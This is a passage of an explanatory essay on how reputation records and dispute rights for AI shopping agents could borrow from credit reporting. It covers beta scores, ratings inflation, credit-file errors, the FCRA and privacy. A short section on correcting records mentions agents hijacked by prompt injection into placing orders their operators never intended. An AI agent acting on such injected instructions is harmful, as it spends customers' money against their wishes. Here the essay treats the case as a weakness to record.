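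Incident reports also need standard labels, because warnings written as free text are hard to find. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn, their shared record, by task description. The tool or data source that an agent had used for the task appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise.

### Only the failures, or everything

An American consumer's credit file holds identifying details, loans and cards with their payment histories, bankruptcies, and a log of who has looked at the file. Most of these have a counterpart in the table above, but a credit file has no equivalent of the table's entry for a change of model.

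Some credit bureaus share only defaults ("black" information), while others also share "white" information such as a borrower's total debts or job history. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) explains why sharing less can make borrowers behave better. In its model, capable borrowers can repay more often by working harder, and incapable borrowers always default. Each bank learns which of its own customers are capable.

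Suppose that 80 of 100 borrowers are capable and 90% of those repay, while the 20 incapable borrowers all default. Eight of the 28 borrowers who default are then capable, so a rival bank that sees only a default will put the chance that the borrower is capable at 8 in 28, or 29%. Capable borrowers therefore pay more for their next loan if they default, so they work harder to repay. If the banks also tell one another who is capable, a rival can dismiss a capable borrower's default as bad luck. Borrowers then work no harder than they would if the banks shared nothing.

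The result depends on strong competition between banks. In an earlier model by the same economists, banks could exploit what they alone knew about their customers, and sharing information about borrowers' quality made borrowers try harder.

A test result or certificate is the closest thing an agent has to a bank's judgement of ability. A shop that sees an excellent test score may excuse a botched order, so the operator loses less by being careless. That is a reason to be wary of certificates, but not to leave completed orders out of the record, since they are evidence of conduct. Without them, a shop couldn't tell an agent with a thousand successful orders from one with none.

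Fuller files also help lenders choose borrowers. PERC (2013), which argues for fuller files, cites simulations using credit reports from five countries. In these simulations, fuller files let lenders accept another 10% of the borrower pool at target default rates of 3% to 4%. The evidence that they affect borrowers' conduct is weaker. *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies* cites a study of 39 countries that linked information sharing to more lending but found mixed evidence on defaults.

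### The beta score

A record keeper that has counted an agent's good and bad dealings can turn them into a score with a short formula:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

This is the *beta* score, named after a probability distribution and introduced in *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). It treats every agent as if the agent had started with one good dealing and one bad one. This follows from assuming that, before any dealings, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The score is the average of those rates, each weighted by how well it fits the record. The same reasoning gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the true rate.

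| Good dealings | Plain success rate | Beta score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.05–0.95 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.47–0.99 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.64–0.97 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.88–0.91 |

An agent with three successes out of three scores lower than one with nine out of ten, because three successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 70% of the time will still succeed three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

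Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish the *level* of a reputation (how good it is) from its *maturity* (how much evidence supports it). The beta score combines the two into one number, so an agent with 3 good dealings out of 3 and an agent with 799 out of 998 both score 0.80. The workshop might sell a grinder to either, but someone entrusting an agent with $50,000 should care about the difference, so a score should be reported with the number of dealings it is based on.

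Cairn uses the beta formula for its reputation score and reports confidence separately. Without the discount for old ratings, confidence is n/(n + 3) for n full-weight ratings, which gives 0 for an unrated agent, 0.5 after three ratings and 0.77 after ten. A shop's software can then tell an unknown agent from a mediocre one, even if both have a reputation score of 0.5.

A long record gives its owner less reason to be careful about the next order. One more failure lowers the score of the agent with three good dealings from 0.80 to 0.67, but it lowers the score of the agent with 900 out of 1,000 only from 0.899 to 0.898. Padilla and Pagano cite a model by Vercammen in which the effects of reputation vanish as credit histories grow longer. Giving recent dealings more weight, as Cairn does, keeps the next dealing important to the score.

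### One number or several

Chishti and colleagues imagine two agents bidding to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. One has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. The other has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 expert-reviewed security audits at 85%. If each agent had a single beta score, the debugger would win by about 0.92 to 0.86, although nobody knows whether it can do an audit. Chishti and colleagues would instead keep a separate "card" for each type of work and consult only the one for security.

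*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) measured how much such *skill-conditional* reputation helps. Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks, for 2,352 attempts in all. Xia and Wang sorted the tasks by main app into seven skills, including phone, music and payments, and compared three ways of choosing an agent.

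| Agent chosen | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The best overall, for every task | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The last row is a ceiling that nobody could reach in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which agent will do best on each task. Grading agents separately for each app closed about a fifth of the gap to that ceiling. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks, while one built on GPT-4o was best at payments.

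Even this modest gain may be overstated. Xia and Wang picked and scored the winners on the same results, and picking a winner seven times gives luck more chances to raise the score than picking one once. The gain was 0.059 to 0.089 when each grade rested on about 9 to 12 attempts, 0.041 with 24 attempts and 0.010 with about 48, on a harder set of tasks. Xia and Wang explain this pattern mainly by how strongly the skills correlate, but luck would also make the gain shrink as the number of attempts grows.

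Grading each skill separately also divides the evidence, as layers do. A record keeper can make up for this by counting evidence from related skills toward a grade at a reduced weight. In a simulation with very different agents and one attempt per skill, this cut the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107.

But borrowing can go badly wrong when an agent has never tried the task being graded. Suppose an agent has one perfect attempt at note-taking and none at phone tasks, and the note-taking attempt counts toward its phone grade at a weight of 0.1. Xia and Wang's formula divides the borrowed successes by the borrowed attempts, so the weight cancels and the phone grade is (0.1 × 1)/0.1 = 1, a perfect score. They found that borrowing only after an agent had attempted the task prevented this. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, as the beta formula does,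 would also help, since it lowers the grade to (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2), or about 0.52.

The case for a single score is mostly practical. The workshop has seconds to decide, any customer can understand that 0.9 is better than 0.7, and an operator can't advertise its best grade and keep quiet about the others. Pooling all of an agent's dealings also gives an answer sooner.

Grading several qualities separately can show why an agent scores badly. When Chard and colleagues had an AI model grade comments on Moltbook, the lowest-scoring agents averaged 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning. A single low score could mean either poor reasoning or bad faith, and a shop should respond differently to each. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, also wants agents to have a separate reputation for each type of task. Under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, raters can already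 label a number "quality" or "liveness", according to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) recommends giving the numbers fixed meanings and counting ratings with evidence separately from those without.

The best compromise is to store detailed entries and compute a single score for each question a counterparty asks. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, already does some of this by selling separate versions of its score for car loans and credit cards. The workshop could ask how often orders of this size from this operator end in a lost dispute, and receive one number along with a count of similar orders. A title company could ask a different question of the same file. Record keepers would first have to agree on what counts as a similar task, and they have no common vocabulary for that yet.

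### Why ratings drift upwards

A score computed from people's opinions can lose its meaning even if nobody cheats. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data for.

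Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments to check whether ratings had risen because freelancers improved. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers estimate that more than half of the rise over six years came from lower standards.

The marketplace also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars.

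Ten months later, the marketplace began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually hid who had given each rating. The ratings started to rise at once, although the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, since freelancers usually couldn't tell who had rated them badly. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm freelancers' prospects. This reluctance is self-reinforcing, because once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does real damage, so a mildly disappointed employer gives five.

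Sympathy doesn't affect ratings that software produces automatically, but the workshop that runs the software may have commercial reasons to be generous. If most of its agent orders came from Meta's Muse, it would have little to gain by annoying Meta. Standards could also shift when a record keeper replaced the AI model that does the rating. When Chard and colleagues had a second model regrade some of the Moltbook comments, the two models gave nearly the same scores to the best and worst comments, but their scores for the middling ones differed by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

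Ranking agents against one another doesn't help much when 85% of ratings are perfect, because the ranking can't separate agents tied at the top. Events that mean the same thing however generous the rater is, such as a lost dispute or a payment that the bank reversed, are safer to rely on. They don't show whether an agent was merely unpleasant to deal with, but that matters little to a shop selling coffee grinders.

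## Errors in the record and the right to correct them

Even a simple entry, such as a lost dispute, can end up in the wrong agent's file. When shops share a record, one wrong entry can cost an operator sales at shops that have never dealt with its agents. There are four kinds of error, and each needs a different correction.

| Error | In a credit file | In an agent's record | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
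| Wrong subject | A stranger's unpaid loan appears in the file of someone with the same name | Forty bad orders count against an operator whose key a thief had stolen | Move the entry |
| False report | A lender reports a missed payment that in fact arrived on time | A shop reports a false dispute, although the grinder never arrived | Delete the entry |
| Stale entry | A debt still appears as unpaid after the borrower has paid it | A complaint describes a model that the operator has since replaced | Update the entry |
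| True entry wrongly interpreted | A borrower counts as late for skipping payments that the lender had agreed to defer | An order counts as the agent's failure because the shop's website crashed | Add the missing fact and recalculate the score |

*Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes how American Honda Finance let customers postpone car payments during the pandemic and promised to keep reporting their accounts as current. The company then reported the accounts as delinquent. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $10.3 million to customers and a $2.5 million penalty. The customers had skipped the payments, but an agreed delay is not evidence of whether someone pays their debts.

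A score can also be wrong even when every entry behind it is accurate. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sent lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a coding error. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle the resulting class action. Equifax said at the time that the underlying credit reports had not changed, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading their own file.

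### How often credit files are wrong

The best evidence comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, sent to Congress in 2012. The FTC recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. Each went through their credit reports from the big bureaus, 2,968 in all, with a researcher who helped them look for errors. They disputed the errors that could affect their credit, and FICO calculated how much the corrections changed their scores.

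Of the participants, 26% found a potentially material error and 21% got at least one report changed. The corrections changed the scores of 13%, with about one participant in 20 seeing a change of more than 25 points and one in 250 a change of more than 100. For 5% of participants, the errors could have made them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. The bureaus had files on roughly 200 million Americans, so 5% would be about 10 million people.

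The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, which can overcount or undercount errors. A bureau has to delete an entry that it can't verify, even if the entry is true, and it may refuse to correct a false one. People also have little reason to dispute a mistake that makes them look better, such as a missing default, so the study provides much less evidence about errors that mislead lenders.

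In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute from the first study. By then, 37 accepted that the disputed information was right. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, and half of those planned to abandon their disputes. The FTC also found that two participants, about 1% of those whose reports had changed, had negative information reappear after a bureau removed it.

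The credit industry interprets the same data more favorably. In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) compared the FTC's results with their own earlier study of 3,876 reports, which the bureaus' trade association funded. People found possible errors in 19% of the reports in that study and 24% in the FTC's. But correcting the errors raised the score by 25 points or more in only about 1% of reports in the earlier study and 2% in the FTC's, so Turner and colleagues conclude that harmful errors are rare.

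Part of the disagreement is over whether to count people or reports. In an example from Turner and colleagues, ten people each read three reports, and two of them each find an error in one report, so 20% of people have an error but only 7% of reports do. The rate per report is the one to use for a single loan application where the lender buys one report, while the rate per person is more useful for somebody who will apply to many lenders over the years. The two rates are easy to confuse. Turner and colleagues write that 2.2% of the FTC's participants had errors that put them in a worse credit tier, but the FTC's figure for people is 5%, so the 2.2% is presumably a share of reports.

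Estimates made before these studies varied even more because they defined errors differently. Turner and colleagues cite a 1992 study for the bureaus' trade association, which implied that errors had led lenders to deny credit to 0.24% of applicants. They also cite a 2004 survey by a consumer group that found mistakes of some kind in 79% of reports.

Newer figures are higher but less reliable. In a 2024 Consumer Reports study, 44% of more than 4,000 volunteers found at least one error in their credit files, and 27% found one serious enough to hurt their credit. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and nobody confirmed the errors by disputing them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, and about 85% concerned credit or other consumer reports. The credit bureaus blame much of this volume on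 "credit repair" firms that send complaints in bulk. Neither set of figures shows whether files have become less accurate since 2012.

### A name on a terrorist list

In 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through the bureau TransUnion, which reported that Ramirez's name matched one on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. A salesman told him the dealership wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name.

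TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Comparing birth dates too would have cleared Ramirez. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of warning in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the 8,185 people in the class action could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses flagged reports about 1,853 of them, and the Court held that this had harmed those people. TransUnion had never sent out the warnings in the other 6,332 people's files, which the majority compared to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

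Names would be even less reliable for matching complaints to agents than for matching records to people, since hundreds of operators might call their product "Shopping Assistant". A signing key or a verified web address is a much better identifier. However, a record keeper that tries to link an operator's old key to its new one, or a shell company to its owner, has to infer the connection, and it can attach one party's record to another, as TransUnion did.

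The ruling might also prevent a customer who finds a false warning in their agent's file from suing for damages until a shop has received the warning. Agents place orders so often that a shop could receive it within hours, but the customer would probably see only a failed checkout.

### Why most flagged agents can be innocent

Even a more careful test than TransUnion's would wrongly flag many honest agents if few agents are dishonest. Suppose 0.5% of a million agents are dishonest, and a record keeper's test flags 90% of them and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,500 dishonest agents and 19,900 honest ones.

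| | Bad agents | Innocent agents | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 5,000 | 995,000 | 99.5% |
| Flagged once | 4,500 | 19,900 | 82% |
| Flagged again by an independent test | 4,050 | 398 | 9% |

The flag correctly marks 90% of the 5,000 bad agents, or 4,500, and wrongly marks 2% of the 995,000 innocent ones, or 19,900. About 82% of the agents it marks are therefore innocent. A shop that heard only that the flag "catches 90% of bad agents" would badly overestimate the danger of a flagged one.

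The workshop might do best to ignore the flag. If it makes $60 on an honest order and loses $220 on a bad one, an order from a flagged agent earns an average of 0.82 × $60 − 0.18 × $220, or about $10. If it made only $40 on an honest order, it would lose money on average and should refuse. Calling the customer is better than accepting or refusing outright if the call costs a few dollars and exposes most of the bad orders.

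A second test with the same error rates would reduce the innocent share to about 9%, but it would miss another 450 bad agents. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. If two record keepers copy the same false complaint, or both link an agent to the wrong operator, their agreement adds no evidence. A shop that sees three warnings therefore needs to know whether they come from three events or from one event recorded in three databases.

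### From libel suits to the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The storekeepers in Tappan's ledgers could fight a false report only by suing. John and Horace Beardsley, merchants in Norwalk, Ohio, sued Tappan over a report that John's wife was about to seek a divorce and alimony, which suggested that they might soon have nothing left for creditors to collect. A jury awarded them $10,000 in 1851, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict on a point of evidence in 1870, long after Tappan had left the business.

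Other courts mostly favoured the agencies. A merchant had no claim over a false report if the agency had sent it in good faith to a subscriber with a real interest in the merchant, such as a wholesaler considering a sale. In *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871), New York's highest court refused to extend this protection to a false report that an agency had sent to all its subscribers, most of whom had no dealings with the merchant. An agency could therefore reduce its legal risk by sending reports only to subscribers who asked for them, even if the reports were often wrong.

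Suing for libel also required the victim to know about the report. As consumer credit bureaus grew in the 20th century, people often had no way to see their files or learn why a lender had refused them. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The act gave people rights within the bureaus' own procedures and, in return, protected the bureaus from most libel suits unless they acted with malice or an intent to injure.

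Suppose a lender turns down Maria, a hypothetical applicant, because of a loan that belongs to somebody else. Her rights work roughly as follows:

1. The lender must tell her that it relied on a credit report and name the bureau that supplied it. This is the notice of *adverse action*.
2. Maria can get a free copy of her file and find the loan.
3. She disputes the entry. As the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* puts it, the bureau must then conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge.
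4. The bureau normally has 30 days. It asks the lender that furnished the entry to check it, and it must correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate or that it can't verify.
5. If the bureau deletes the loan, Maria can have it notify anyone who recently received the old report.

Before any dispute, the bureau must also use reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, though it isn't automatically liable for every mistake. The original act required only that an investigation take "a reasonable period of time", according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Congress added the 30-day limit in 1996, along with duties for furnishers. A bureau may reject a dispute as frivolous, but the U.S. Code requires it to tell the person within five business days, give reasons and say what information it would need.

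Businesses don't have these rights, because the act protects only individuals. Dun & Bradstreet, the successor to Tappan's agency, told five subscribers in 1976 that a Vermont building contractor called Greenmoss had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student the agency paid to read court records had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the firm. Greenmoss learned of the report from its bank and had to sue for defamation. The Supreme Court upheld its $350,000 award in 1985. Most operators of AI agents are companies, so under current law they would be in Greenmoss's position.

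### Where disputes go wrong

Maria's dispute can formally satisfy each step and still fail to correct the error. The bureau usually reduces her explanation to a short code and sends it to the lender. An employee or program there compares the disputed entry with the lender's database. If that database contains the original mistake, the two match, and the lender reports the debt as verified. The bureau then sends Maria a letter saying that it has investigated.

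Kuehn and colleagues describe recent cases against two of the big bureaus over this process. In a January 2025 order, the CFPB found that Equifax's automated procedures excluded legitimate documents, that its online form kept people from explaining their disputes properly, and that it accepted lenders' answers that were illogical or contradicted its own data. The CFPB sued Experian the same month, alleging that it failed to pass on all the relevant information and sometimes sent lenders the wrong dispute codes.

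Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that on October 22 a California court rejected another attempt to dismiss parts of the Experian suit. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes an Illinois case in which a woman said that her card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account, but her report kept showing a growing balance and a debt that the issuer had written off. She alleged that the bureaus had not reasonably investigated her dispute, and in January the court refused to dismiss her claims. These early rulings do not decide whether either bureau's conduct was unlawful.

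Federal regulators have pulled back from policing credit reporting. In March 2025 the CFPB dropped a suit that accused Acima of furnishing inaccurate data about millions of people. In May it withdrew almost all its guidance on the FCRA and abandoned a proposed rule that would have treated many data brokers as credit bureaus. The FCRA's duties still apply, but their enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits. Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

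In 2022 the CFPB issued an opinion that bureaus should screen out entries that can't be true, such as an account that was overdue before it opened. Kuehn and colleagues did not find this opinion on the CFPB's withdrawal list. A record keeper for agents could easily do the same by automatically rejecting a complaint about an order with no valid signature, or a delivery failure dated before the sale.

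### Correcting an agent's record

Record keepers for agents could copy Maria's rights, but some errors are harder to investigate. Suppose a thief steals an operator's key on Monday and uses it to order forty grinders on Tuesday, and the operator cancels the key on Wednesday. Every order has a valid signature, so a record keeper that only asked the workshop to confirm its report would find that the operator's key had signed the orders.

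American credit law treats identity theft separately for this reason. A victim who files the right report can have the bureau block the resulting debts from their file. An operator could have a similar right, using its access logs and the time it cancelled the key as evidence. A cancellation before the first complaint is fairly convincing, but one made a month later, when the operator's score has already collapsed, is much less so. In place of the forty bad orders, the record should then show that the operator lost control of a key for two days, which is true and which a bank would want to know.

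A hijacked agent is a harder case because the operator's own software placed the order. Kuehn and colleagues describe a close human parallel, in which an abusive partner forces someone to sign for a loan. The victim's signature is real, despite the lack of consent. In December 2024 the CFPB asked whether it should treat debts incurred without "effective consent" as identity theft, which would let victims block them. Victims' advocates supported the idea, but the credit industry replied that the CFPB lacked the authority and that credit repair firms would abuse the change. The CFPB had taken no further step by the time Kuehn and colleagues wrote.

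A coerced loan doesn't show whether the victim would willingly take on a debt and not repay it. A successful prompt injection, however, exposes a weakness in the agent that matters to the next shop until the operator fixes it, so the record keeper should mark the entry as an attack instead of blocking it.

A record can also blame the wrong agent when several agents handle an order. Suppose the customer asked for an electric grinder, but the buying agent chose one with a hand crank and passed the payment to a third agent. When the customer disputes the charge, the workshop's software may report the payment agent, whose signature is on the order, even though that agent followed its instructions. The record keeper could discover this only by comparing each signed grant in order, starting with the customer's, and a company in the middle may have removed the relevant detail. Where grants are missing,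 the record keeper should list the responsible party as unknown.

The operator, the customer and the developer might all want to dispute the same entry. The operator has the logs, the customer knows what the instructions were, and the developer may object that its model was blamed for an error caused by a badly written prompt. Each should be able to file a dispute, but should have to identify the part of the entry they think is wrong. A customer who only wants to correct what the record says they asked for shouldn't have to explain everything else that happened.

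An agent could also check its own file every hour and dispute any unfavourable entry, with an argument that would take a person a day to write. The cost of investigating would quickly become a problem, as the Dutch municipality found with its property-tax objections. Record keepers could reject frivolous disputes, or charge a fee and refund it if the dispute succeeds. But a fee would also deter some honest operators, and American law forbids bureaus to charge individuals for a reinvestigation.

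Thirty days is also a long time to wait in this market. An operator that normally gets 3,000 orders a year would expect about 250 in that time, and could lose most of them because of a serious flag. Suspending every disputed entry would avoid this, but a cheat could then dispute its whole record and place hundreds of bad orders before anyone ruled on the disputes. A record keeper might instead suspend an entry only if it is the sole reason for a warning, and require the operator to deposit enough money to cover the harm if the complaint proves true.

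None of these rights helps an operator that doesn't know about the error. A shop that refuses an agent because of its record could send a short machine-readable message naming the record keeper and the main reason for the refusal. Some shops will resist, because fraudsters could use the reasons to learn what to avoid. Lenders have the same worry but must still give reasons for refusing credit, although they don't have to reveal the formula behind a score. Naming the record keeper helps a fraudster very little, so at least that should be compulsory.

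A correction also has to reach everyone who used the false entry. This should be easier for agents than for people, since software makes the queries and can receive the corrections. But a shop might have stored its own copy or used the old score to make a blocklist, and the record keeper can't be sure that the shop has updated either.

### Whether an agent's score is a consumer report

American law might already give customers some of these rights. The FCRA applies if a score on an agent is a *consumer report*. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; rules of construction* defines a consumer report as a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a consumer's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". A "consumer" is an individual. According to IAPP's *Consumer Report*, the definition also requires that someone use the information, expect to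 use it or have collected it to help decide whether the consumer is eligible for personal credit or insurance, a job, or certain other things.

Whether a score bears on a consumer depends mostly on which agent it describes. If an assistant shops for only one customer, a file showing that 6 of its last 40 orders ended in a disputed charge is largely about that customer. A score for Muse across all its users describes software and the company that runs it. A score for a manufacturer's purchasing agent also falls outside the definition, since a manufacturer is not an individual. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home for their own shopping is an individual, however the record keeper labels the file.

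The purpose test is easier to meet than it looks, because the other permitted purposes include a business's legitimate need for information about a transaction that the consumer started, such as a purchase. TeleCheck, which advised shops whether to accept a customer's cheque, paid $3.5 million in 2014 to settle FTC charges that it had mishandled disputes under the FCRA. A service that advised shops whether to accept a customer's agent would do something quite similar.

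The workshop could keep notes on its customers without becoming a credit bureau, because the act excludes a report that covers only "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". It could also tell another shop about a bad experience with one of its own orders. But a company that regularly collected such notes from hundreds of shops and sold the result would not qualify for the exclusion, because it would be reporting the shops' experiences rather than its own.

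A plain identity check may fall outside the FCRA too. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Foot Locker Obtains Summary Judgment in FCRA Class Action* describes a worker who argued that an immigration status check was a consumer report because an Equifax-owned company ran it, but the court disagreed. That decision concerned a government system for checking whether people may work, so it only weakly supports the view that a service could confirm an agent's operator and permission without triggering the FCRA.

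In the most relevant pending case, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. Eightfold sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. According to the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint*, the company assembled profiles from sources such as social media and location data, and applicants had no meaningful chance to see or dispute the results. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold denied this and said it does "not scrape social media and the like".

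Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argued that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information for their own purposes, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The judge heard arguments on August 4. The main questions are whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether the exclusion for first-hand transactions applies, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). As of September, the court had not ruled.

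If Eightfold wins, the ruling might protect a company that sold the workshop a program for scoring agents using the workshop's own sales. It would give much less protection to a bureau that pooled reports from many shops, since Eightfold's defence is that it does no such pooling. If the applicants win, the act could cover even the workshop's program, at least when it scored an individual's agent.

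Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool looks more like a source of consumer reports as it moves from organising facts, such as employment dates, to judging a person's qualities. A bureau that supplied only counts of lost disputes and left the scoring to the shops would still be taking a risk, because an ordinary credit file is also mostly a list of facts. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance saying that what matters is how a buyer uses the information, whatever method produced it. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute.

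### Scores under European law

European courts have gone further in regulating the score itself. EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could deny making any decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

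In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business found her credit insufficient. The court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit business had actually applied to her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the credit business claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

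A shop that automatically refused every agent below a certain score would be acting much like the banks that relied on SCHUFA. If the score concerned one customer's agent, the record keeper might have to offer human review and explain, for example, that the order would have gone through with two fewer disputed charges. The record keeper could still argue that being unable to buy a coffee grinder is not a significant effect. The Austrian case makes that argument harder for phone contracts, but a grinder is easier to buy elsewhere. Only people have these rights, so a company would have to rely on other law, even if every shop refused its agents because of the same score.

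## What an agent's record reveals about its user

The record of an assistant that shops for only one customer is in effect a record of that customer, showing what they buy, what they can afford and how often they ask for refunds. It may also show things they have never told any shop. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals their health, their budget and their wish to leave their job, whereas a list of the airline websites they visited would show only that they might be travelling.

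No company involved in the booking needs all of this information. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, but not about the interview. Flanagan worries that systems for passing intentions and authority along a chain of agents could let someone combine all these details.

Even the coffee grinder order reveals the customer's spending limit. To check the chain of grants, the workshop reads the customer's original permission, which allows up to $250. The grinder costs $220, so a less honest seller could raise the price by $30.

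### Linking one dealing to another

Two dealings are *linkable* if somebody can tell that the same person was behind both. Privacy researchers use *bits* to measure how close a set of clues comes to identifying somebody. Each bit halves the number of people the clues could fit. About 33 bits are enough to pick one person out of everyone alive, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Knowing that a person lives in a certain town of 8,000 people gives about 20 bits, their sex one more, and their birthday without the year about 8.5. Together these leave around 11 people (8,000/(2 × 365)), and adding the year of birth would often leave just one.

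A company that tracks people has to collect identifying clues one by one, and some will be wrong or overlap. If only one person uses an agent, a stable identifier for the agent supplies all 33 bits needed to pick that person out of the world's population. The identifier "agent 4471" contains no name, but a workshop that shipped a grinder to the agent's user knows the delivery address. If a pharmacy and a recruitment site have also dealt with agent 4471, anyone who obtains all three businesses' records can put a name and address to the prescriptions and the job search.

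Removing the identifier may not hide who the user is, because AI models can link people by what they write. A blog post by Servury describes a study in which language models correctly matched 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News to public profiles, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. About one in ten of the matches they proposed was wrong. A list of orders may be harder to match because it contains fewer personal remarks than a forum history, but a log of everything a user told their agent could be easier.

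### One number for every file

The US Social Security number is a stable identifier that has long been used beyond its original purpose. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an official history, explains that the government created it in 1936 only to track workers' earnings for their pensions. Names would not have worked because too many people shared them. According to a news story of the time, New York's Fred Smiths were confused with one another so often that they formed "Fred Smiths, Incorporated" to sort out the mix-ups.

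Other agencies found it easier to reuse the Social Security number than to issue their own. A 1943 presidential order told federal agencies to use it in new systems of permanent account numbers, though most waited until computers arrived in the 1960s. The tax service adopted it in 1962 and veterans' hospitals in 1966, and Congress required banks to collect it from all customers in 1970. A government report concluded in 1973 that the number was unsuitable as a national identifier, but Congress still let states demand it for driver's licences in 1976 and extended its use to blood donors in 1988. Because all these files shared a number, anyone with two of them could join them.

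Banks and other businesses also began to treat knowing a person's Social Security number as evidence of identity, as if it were a password, even though the numbers were often exposed. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets that showed the number of an executive's secretary, and by 1943, 5,755 people were using it as their own. In 2004 about 42 million Medicare cards displayed the holder's full number, and 41 states showed people's numbers in some public records. AARP's *The 9-Digit Number That Changed America's Identity* describes the number as the passkey to Americans' financial lives, which makes it valuable to thieves. Victims can ask for a new number, but only as a last resort, because their existing records stay under the old one.

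The 2017 Equifax breach showed the risk of keeping so much in one place. Intruders entered through the web portal where people disputed errors in their credit files, using a flaw for which a security update had been available for two months. Inside, they found unencrypted passwords that opened dozens of other databases. Over about eleven weeks, they copied the personal details of roughly 147 million people, including Social Security numbers for most of them. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million.

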